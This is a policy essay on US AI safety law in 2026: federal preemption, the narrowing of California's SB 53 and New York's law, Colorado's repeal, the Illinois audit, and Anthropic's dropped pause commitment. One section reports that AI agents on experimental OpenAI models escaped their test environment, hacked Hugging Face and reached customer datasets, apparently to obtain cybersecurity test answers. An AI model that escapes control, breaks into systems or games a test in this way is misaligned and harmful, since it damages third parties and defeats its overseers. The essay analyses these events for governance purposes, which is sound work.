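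Congress may not pass the whole package. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed. If legislators have to bargain, giving up the evaluators to keep the waiting period would be a poor trade. Testing and the blocking power are a more useful pair, because each supplies what the other lacks.

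### What a federal law would take away

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. For a state regime, this is like removing a component, since the displaced component stops applying whether or not the federal law has an equivalent. The extreme case was a moratorium that Obernolte supported in 2025. Bullock says it would have replaced all state laws specific to AI with essentially nothing.

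For three years, the Great American AI Act would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock thought courts would probably read this to cover more than the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and so judged the draft harmful overall, despite calling it the best federal framework yet. Bullock would have accepted a one-to-one trade, in which a federal audit rule replaced a state's audit rule, and likewise for disclosure and incident reporting.

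FRONTIER is much closer to such a trade because it displaces state law only in those three areas. The trade could well improve safety. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for its auditors, while a federal agency could license auditors and set a minimum standard for their work. The federal government also has more staff and expertise, and Bullock argues that it should start building its capacity now, before the need is urgent.

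However, relying on one federal regulator creates a single point of failure. Now, if federal officials lose interest in a risk, the attorneys general of three states may still pursue it. A one-to-one trade can keep every component on paper while removing these backups. The backups would matter most when the federal office was badly run or short of money, and FRONTIER gives its new office no funds. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, told Hashim that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can develop over time, which Anthropic's draft did not do.

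Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes him as also saying that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A floor keeps the states as backups. Developers may then have to follow several sets of rules, though this burden is fairly light while the three state laws have so much in common. As a political reason for some preemption, Cimino said that certain members of Congress are reluctant to pass any safety law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere.

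FRONTIER would preempt state law in exchange for federal duties, which is a fair trade, but the bill also has a drafting gap, because nothing in it ends the preemption if those duties are lost. If a developer persuaded a court that the federal disclosure rules violate the First Amendment, the court could strike down those rules and leave the preemption clause standing. California could then no longer enforce its own disclosure law, and no federal one would replace it. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the preemption of a state duty whenever the matching federal duty is no longer in force.

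## What happened when US states removed components from their AI laws?

States have cut several components from their own AI safety bills and statutes, though Congress has not yet displaced any state AI safety law. California and New York dropped audits and limits on release between their first bills and their final laws. Colorado repealed a duty of care and kept a narrower set of rights. Illinois then passed a law that includes an audit requirement.

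When a state removes a component from its AI law, the rest of the law could become less effective as companies learn that nobody checks what they publish. The rest could also keep working, because the removed component did little or because other laws do the same job. Or the component could return. The record is too short to test these predictions fully. No state has yet removed a component from an AI law already in operation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill, and New York and Colorado made their cuts before their laws took effect. These cases can therefore show how a law works without a component, but not what happens when companies and officials lose one they relied on.

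| State | Lost | Remaining or new | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Reasonable-care duties, audit, shutdown capability, release ban, oversight board | Published frameworks, release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Audit, employee protections, release ban | Published frameworks, incident reports, release reports, a new oversight office | From 1 January 2027 |
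| Colorado | Duty of care, impact assessments, risk-management programmes, reports to the attorney general | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review | From 1 January 2027, if the attorney general finishes the rules |
| Illinois | Nothing | The California and New York model plus an annual audit | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, state Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the whole system down before they began training. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and make reasonable efforts to prevent it. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, describes these requirements.

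An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records and asked a court for an order. If a model caused harm or an imminent danger, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first offence and $150 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

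Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to follow from evidence about where AI was heading. The first reason doesn't explain the later cuts, since SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The second explains them better, because Newsom convened a group of experts and Wiener built SB 53 largely on their recommendations for transparency and incident reporting. But the experts also recommended outside assessment of models, which SB 53 at first left out.

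Critics called SB 1047's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The objection is reasonable for open models, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, but it is weaker for models that run only on the developer's own computers. A July 2025 committee version of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down the copies they controlled, but didn't require them to have that ability.

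The same version added an annual audit, starting in 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, and where the framework was too unclear to judge compliance. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also acknowledged warnings that AI auditing was immature, that there were no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models, so it gave the market four years to grow before audits began.

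The final law doesn't require an audit. The delay had already dealt with the shortage of auditors, so that shortage can't fully explain the cut. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

The removal of other parts of the July version drew less notice. Developers would have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. A loss of control that led to a loss of property would have counted as a reportable incident, whereas the final law requires death or bodily injury. The July version also protected any employee who reported a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the law now covers only staff whose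 work involves such risks. California's general labour law still protects anyone who reports a violation of law, so the main loss is protection for other employees who report something dangerous but legal.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. That rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

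OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

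Critics of SB 1047 often complained that nobody could know what "reasonable" care required. SB 53 avoided that problem by holding each company to a document it wrote itself, but that document could also be vague, and the company could reinterpret it. The first dispute was about what such a document meant. The July version of the bill would have required auditors to identify unclear passages, but audits were not to start until 2030, too late for GPT-5.3-Codex. The duty to report a newly crossed threshold, however, would have applied from the beginning, so the attorney general would have heard about the model's rating directly from OpenAI.

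The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since. This could be because OpenAI's reading was right, the case was too uncertain to bring, or officials are still working on it.

### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

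Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener thought this was a mistake. The July 2025 version might have covered it because it defined property to include intangible property, though lawyers could argue over whether copying a dataset causes a loss of it. The gap weakens the best reason for preferring the narrower law, which is that California could regulate lightly at first while it collected evidence. California needed a broad enough definition of an incident to collect that evidence.

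California Attorney General Rob Bonta used older law instead. His office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. On its first page, his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by the whole community, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the attack didn't affect its own customers' data.

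The suit gives some support to the prediction that a law can still work with components removed, because other law supplied part of what SB 53 lacks. A court could order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public, much as it could have under SB 1047. OpenAI's public statements about safety also became evidence against it, so even voluntary disclosure can have legal consequences when a general law punishes deception.

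The Unfair Competition Law is also a poor substitute because its penalties could be small and are hard to predict. It allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. But a company would find it hard to predict the sum, which weakens the deterrent.

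The lack of information was a bigger problem. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 incidents, according to the complaint, and answered the attorney general's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted safety records, and an auditor might already have read them. Officials who rely on general law have to investigate after the damage is done, and they have to get their information from a company that expects them to sue.

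These events fit better with a law that required little from the start than with one that has decayed. They don't show decay, meaning that companies comply less carefully over time, because there is no earlier period to compare with and no published count of incident reports. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

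### New York removed a ban and added an office

Accounts differ on what New York removed and when. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's summary, lists the audit, the employee protections and the release ban among the cuts in the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. But legislators had already cut the audit and the employee protections before they passed the bill in June 2025. There was similar confusion in California, where the Assembly committee called the audit "arguably the most significant difference" between the two states' bills in July 2025 and used it to argue for an audit in SB 53, a month after New York had dropped its own.

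The March amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Most of the other changes bring New York's law into line with California's, and several copy its definitions almost word for word. This lets a developer write one framework for both states, and lawyers and officials in each can learn from how the other applies the same terms.

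Removing the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models eliminated the only rule that did not depend on what the developer had promised. Under the ban, a developer that released such a model would have broken the law even if it had followed its own framework perfectly.

New York did adjust the rest of its law, as the theory of the second best suggests a legislature should. The amendments added requirements for a report at each release and for summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. They also moved oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience regulating companies' cybersecurity, and made large developers pay towards the office's costs. The office can write rules, and the law specifically lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", whereas California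 gives its agency no such power. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update which developers the law covers, but the final version only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the new office will make up for any of what the legislature removed. The office could ask for more detail about tests without going back to the legislature. It is much less likely to be able to use a power to require reports to recreate a ban on dangerous releases.

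### Colorado repealed its duty before anyone used it

Colorado's legislature removed a duty of care from its AI law but kept the accompanying disclosure rules. The law concerned automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat, rather than catastrophic risk.

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an automated system. Companies that used such systems also had to assess their impact every year, run a risk-management programme and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. Colorado repealed all of these requirements in May 2026. Under the new law, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision. If the decision goes against them,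 the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

Industry groups had called Colorado's original law unworkable and especially burdensome for small companies. In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. The state agreed to hold off enforcement, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new text avoids the terms "AI" and "discrimination", which suggests that its drafters considered the risk of political and legal attack as much as which duties worked. They had no evidence of which duties worked because the original law never took effect.

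The remaining rights help with individual mistakes more than with patterns. Suppose a lender's system screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and rejects 300 from one and 200 from the other. Each of the 500 rejected people can get an explanation and ask for a review. But nobody can see the difference between the groups from a single explanation, and the law no longer requires anyone to look for it. The yearly impact assessment was the component most likely to reveal it.

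Other laws again cover part of the gap. Existing state and federal bans on discrimination still apply in full, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and companies must keep records of these decisions for three years. A rejected applicant who suspects a pattern can therefore sue and ask for the evidence. But as with the hidden reports on medical devices, the evidence helps only someone who already has a reason to ask for it. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general completes the necessary rules by then, so its results are unknown too.

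### The audit returns in Illinois

Illinois legislators modeled their bill on the California and New York laws and added the audit that both had dropped. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Illinois delayed the audits to address this, much as California's committee had proposed, but allowed about 18 months from signature instead of four years.

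The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, justified bringing back the audit by pointing to harm from AI itself, including an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Support from two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits presumably helped too. Legislators were not responding to visible harm caused by the audit's absence, and they finished the bill in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

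Illinois also made its audit requirement harder to remove indirectly. All three states let a developer meet some state duties by following a designated federal standard that is roughly equivalent. In Illinois, that standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A federal disclosure rule without audits would therefore not release a developer from the state's audit. Congress could still override the requirement outright, as the FRONTIER Act would.

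Connecticut enacted another missing component, protection for whistleblowers at developers of the most capable models. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act on 27 May 2026, two months after New York enacted its final law without employee protections. It is unclear how much the act helps people who work in New York.

The components that have come back all produce or check information. No state has restored the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases or created a new duty of care for these developers. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass its audit and still release something risky. He wanted outside experts to judge a model's risks and whether it was ready for release. So far, the prediction that removed components would return has come true only for those that developers were willing to accept.

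### Was the narrower law worth having?

Compliance cost is a weak reason to exempt the largest AI developers from audits. Suppose a full audit took five person-years at $500,000 each. The $2.5 million cost would be 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois will require to be audited, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Cost was a better argument in Colorado, where the original law covered many ordinary employers and lenders that had only bought an AI system.

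The lack of qualified auditors justified delaying the audit duty, as Illinois did, but not omitting it. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements is harder to answer, and a legislature that can't supply a standard for auditors to apply might reasonably wait for one.

The most persuasive defence of the cuts is that a narrower law is more likely to pass. Suppose a full law would prevent 100 units of harm but has a 20% chance of enactment, while a narrow one would prevent 30 and has a 90% chance. The narrow law would prevent more harm in expectation, 27 units against 20. But this result depends on how much the components rely on one another. If the narrow law requires disclosure without audits or enforcement powers, and so prevents only 15 units, its expected value falls to 13.5 and holding out for the full law would be better.

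The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that banned unreasonably dangerous releases, but the governors kept both bans from becoming law. California's SB 1047 therefore protected nobody, while SB 53, its narrower successor, passed the Senate 37–0 in an early form and gave other states a text to copy. Illinois was able to add an audit to that text with hardly any opposition, which makes it easier to defend a narrow law as a first step. That defence depends on legislators later adding what they left out, and California's haven't yet restored the audit they once planned for 2030.

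## Does removing one component cost the others their legitimacy?

People have to keep accepting a narrow law until legislators add the components they left out. Their acceptance matters because much of a safety regime depends on voluntary help. Employees choose whether to report a danger, outside testers choose whether to work with a company, and legislators choose whether to extend a law or abandon it. If removing one component makes these people doubt the rest, the remaining components may also become less effective.

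### Being accepted and deserving it

A regime can be legitimate in the sense that people accept it as rightful, or in the sense that it deserves their acceptance. The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) gives the usual definition of the first sense, a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of the society around it. An organisation can therefore depart a long way from those norms and stay legitimate if nobody notices. It can also stay legitimate after a lapse that people notice, if they dismiss it as a one-off, but a series of lapses is harder to dismiss.

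Julia Black, the regulation scholar who criticised smart regulation, extended the idea in 2008 to regimes in which several public and private bodies share the work, as in AI. Each body has several audiences, which judge it by different standards. Some ask whether it has legal authority and follows proper procedure, others whether it is democratic, fair or effective. A change that satisfies one audience can alienate another. For example, when New York removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the law probably became more acceptable to developers and less so to people who fear those models.

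Suchman and Black mainly explain why people accept an organisation and leave open whether people should accept it. One reasonable test is whether people would still accept a safety regime if they knew exactly who checks what and what happens after a bad result.

A component can keep working but lose acceptance. Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests worked as well after the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 as before, but some people trusted its safety policy less. Conversely, Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation without reducing its members' pollution.

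### How doubt could spread

Removing a component shows that the people responsible for the regime can withdraw their promises. How much this should lower trust in their other promises depends on how unusual the withdrawn one was.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a company is reliable and keeps 90% of its promises, and a 30% chance that it is unreliable and keeps 30%. The outsider then expects the company to keep any given promise with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. If the company withdraws a promise, the outsider's estimate of the chance that it is reliable falls to 25%, because unreliable companies withdraw promises much more often. The outsider then expects it to keep each of its other promises with probability 45%.

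But suppose the promise was so hard to keep that even a reliable company would have withdrawn it 60% of the time, and an unreliable one 90% of the time. Withdrawing it is then weaker evidence that the company is unreliable, and the outsider's confidence in the other promises falls only to about 67%. The pause commitment was probably the hardest promise for Anthropic to keep. Dropping it is therefore a better reason to doubt the company's next difficult promise than to doubt that it will keep running its existing filters.

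Doubt can also spread when a check remains in place but no longer has consequences. The accounting scholar Michael Power called audits "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine a company's control systems instead of what the company does, and that their reports reassure people whether or not anything changes.

Anthropic's evaluations could become a ritual of this kind for the most dangerous models. A test result near one of the higher thresholds once brought the company closer to a possible pause, but now it goes into a report that may justify continuing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main purpose of supporting organisations such as METR was for their tests to supply the "if" that triggers a "then". Chris Painter of METR worried that without this tripwire, danger could rise slowly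 with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

A check that has become an empty ritual gives people misplaced confidence until an accident exposes it. Outsiders often can't tell which checks were empty, so they may also stop trusting the ones that worked. But doubt about a check can also lead people to strengthen it. Power observed that people usually respond to a failed audit by demanding better audits. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean audit reports, Congress created a new body to oversee auditors.

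Finally, removing a component can break a bargain in which one side accepted a burden in return for it. Mowshowitz says many people who feared AI saw Anthropic's old policy as a "de facto compromise" in which they would tolerate the company building more powerful models, and it would pause if it couldn't make them safe. Some of them went to work there, and others criticised it less. When the company dropped the pause commitment, they couldn't take back the support they had already given. Someone in this position can feel cheated even if they agree that the new policy is wiser.

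The gap in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause could cause a similar grievance, because California could lose its disclosure law and get no federal one in return.

### Had Anthropic's staff called the policy binding?

Anthropic's policy had always allowed the company to revise it, so much of the argument in February was about what employees had told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him. According to Mowshowitz, employees also told Habryka they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

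A critic complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had been describing where the policy drew its lines, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. That reading is possible, but a critic who asks when a company would pause presumably also wants to know whether it could change the rule first.

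Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more, saying that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the new policy reflects. Thomas called this poor judgement and admitted sharing in it, but defended the new policy as a substantial improvement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that Anthropic was making any kind of U-turn.

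Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, said Anthropic and its staff had used the stronger impression of the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. On regulation, he replied that companies had adopted such commitments to make it easier to write them into law. Both could be right, since a voluntary policy can delay a law and also provide the text for it. California, New York and the EU later based parts of their rules on company frameworks.

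Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made future cooperation among companies and governments harder. He now wants the company to say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic to the reasons for the change, but understand why people might trust Anthropic's new commitments less. They think the company can rebuild trust only by keeping them.

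These reactions show that some well-informed people lost trust, but not how many others did. Most of the people quoted follow AI companies closely, and some had little trust to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

### Does an honest retreat deserve more trust?

Even the harshest critics mostly preferred that a company back away from its commitments openly rather than secretly. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund would also rather have a company admit its limits than leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

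This reply is persuasive about what Anthropic deserves. If the company was never going to pause, some people accepted the old policy only because they misunderstood it. Dropping the promise corrected that misunderstanding, and may have made the policy less accepted but more deserving of acceptance.

Even then, people may not trust the company again. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), a laboratory study, Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people repeatedly decide whether to entrust money to a partner who at first let them down. Trust recovered after the partner behaved well for several rounds, but never fully if the partner had also deceived them, even after an apology and a promise to change.

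A money game between strangers is very different from a dispute over a safety policy, but the study suggests why critics care so much about what employees said in 2023. If Anthropic behaves well, people who believe it changed its mind may come to trust it again, while those who believe it misled them may not.

The reaction also affects what other companies will promise. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that safety advocates were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. If that pattern holds, the safest course for a company is to promise nothing. But people can't let a broken promise pass, because public anger was the main penalty for breaking this one. A voluntary commitment depends on its reputation because nobody can enforce it once people stop expecting the company to keep it, whereas an attorney general can enforce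 even an unpopular law.

Anthropic's defenders can point to some of its conduct since February. The company met its filter-testing goal early and delayed training its next model by about two months, though no published commitment required the delay. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Two months may not qualify, but many critics expected less from a company that had just dropped its promise to pause.

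### The resignations of 2026

Seven months after the revision, several people who had worked on AI at these companies said publicly that the companies were not being careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work, which he did not call fake, couldn't withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

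The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

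Joe Benton also left Anthropic's safety team, and about two weeks later Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) asked for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. California and New York had dropped such assessments from their bills when they removed the audits.

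David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in early October and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He said OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He called for layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power (Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

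Outside scientists made similar criticisms. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September, said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported in October on an open letter that also asked for AI breaches to be made public. That month, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged staff to resign. It argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in where these researchers go, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that competes for them, but he had been warning about these risks for several years before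 he founded it.

None of this proves that removing one component made people doubt the others. Coxon's main complaint was about competition. Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, telling NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). The statements also followed the July disclosures that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems, which would have alarmed people whatever Anthropic's policy said. And employees who stay because they are satisfied with their company's safety work are rarely reported in the news.

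The departures show how a loss of acceptance could make a regime less effective. If the most worried employees leave, less worried colleagues will run the evaluations and decide whether a result is serious, and fewer people inside will be inclined to report a danger. But Benton left to join METR, so departures can also strengthen the outside checks on a company. Whether the regime gains overall depends on how much those outsiders can see, and Bengio acknowledges that people inside have far more information than the public does.

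### Can a partial regime be worse than none?

Some critics argue that a weak regime is worse than no regime because it persuades people that the danger is under control. Governor Newsom used a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning of "a false sense of security". The argument holds only if the false reassurance does more harm than the remaining components prevent.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 1% with no law, 0.9% with a partial law and 0.4% with a full one. Suppose also that, without a partial law, legislators have a 40% chance of passing the full law within a few years. The expected yearly risk after those years is then 0.4 × 0.4% + 0.6 × 1% = 0.76%. If the partial law reassures legislators and the chance of a full law falls to 20%, the expected risk is 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 0.9% = 0.80%, slightly worse than without the partial law. If the chance falls only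 to 30%, the expected risk is 0.75%, which is slightly better. If the partial law instead gives legislators a text to build on and raises the chance to 50%, the expected risk falls to 0.65%.

Experiments on environmental policy suggest that the reassurance is real. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially if every company in the industry had joined. By that logic, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would reassure people more if Meta joined too, regardless of how good its standards were.

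David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). People were less willing to support the tax when they could instead choose a policy that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that people are falsely reassured partly because they don't know how little a measure does, and that a government can reduce this false reassurance without removing the measure.

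Neither experiment was about AI, and people may react differently to a technology that already frightens them. Ordinary polls about trust in AI companies don't settle the question because they don't compare reactions to different regimes. A researcher could describe California's law to one group and the same law with an audit to another, then ask both groups how safe they feel and how much more regulation they want. The researcher could also tell a third group that legislators had removed the audit from the bill, to test whether the removal itself causes distrust.

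There is little evidence so far that partial AI laws have stopped people from asking for more. Illinois added an audit to the California and New York model within a year of SB 53's passage, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. But much of the recent pressure followed publicly visible incidents. Reassurance does the most damage before the first serious accident, when a partial regime looks successful because nothing has gone wrong yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about voluntary commitments concerns such a period, and nobody can now show what governments would have done without those commitments.

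If a partial regime falsely reassures the public, that is a stronger reason to describe it accurately than to repeal it. Repeal would remove whatever protection the regime provides, such as the whistleblower rights in SB 53, which help employees however safe the public feels. A legislature that drops an audit requirement could still make each published safety report state on its first page which of its claims someone outside the company has checked and whether anyone has the power to stop the model's release.
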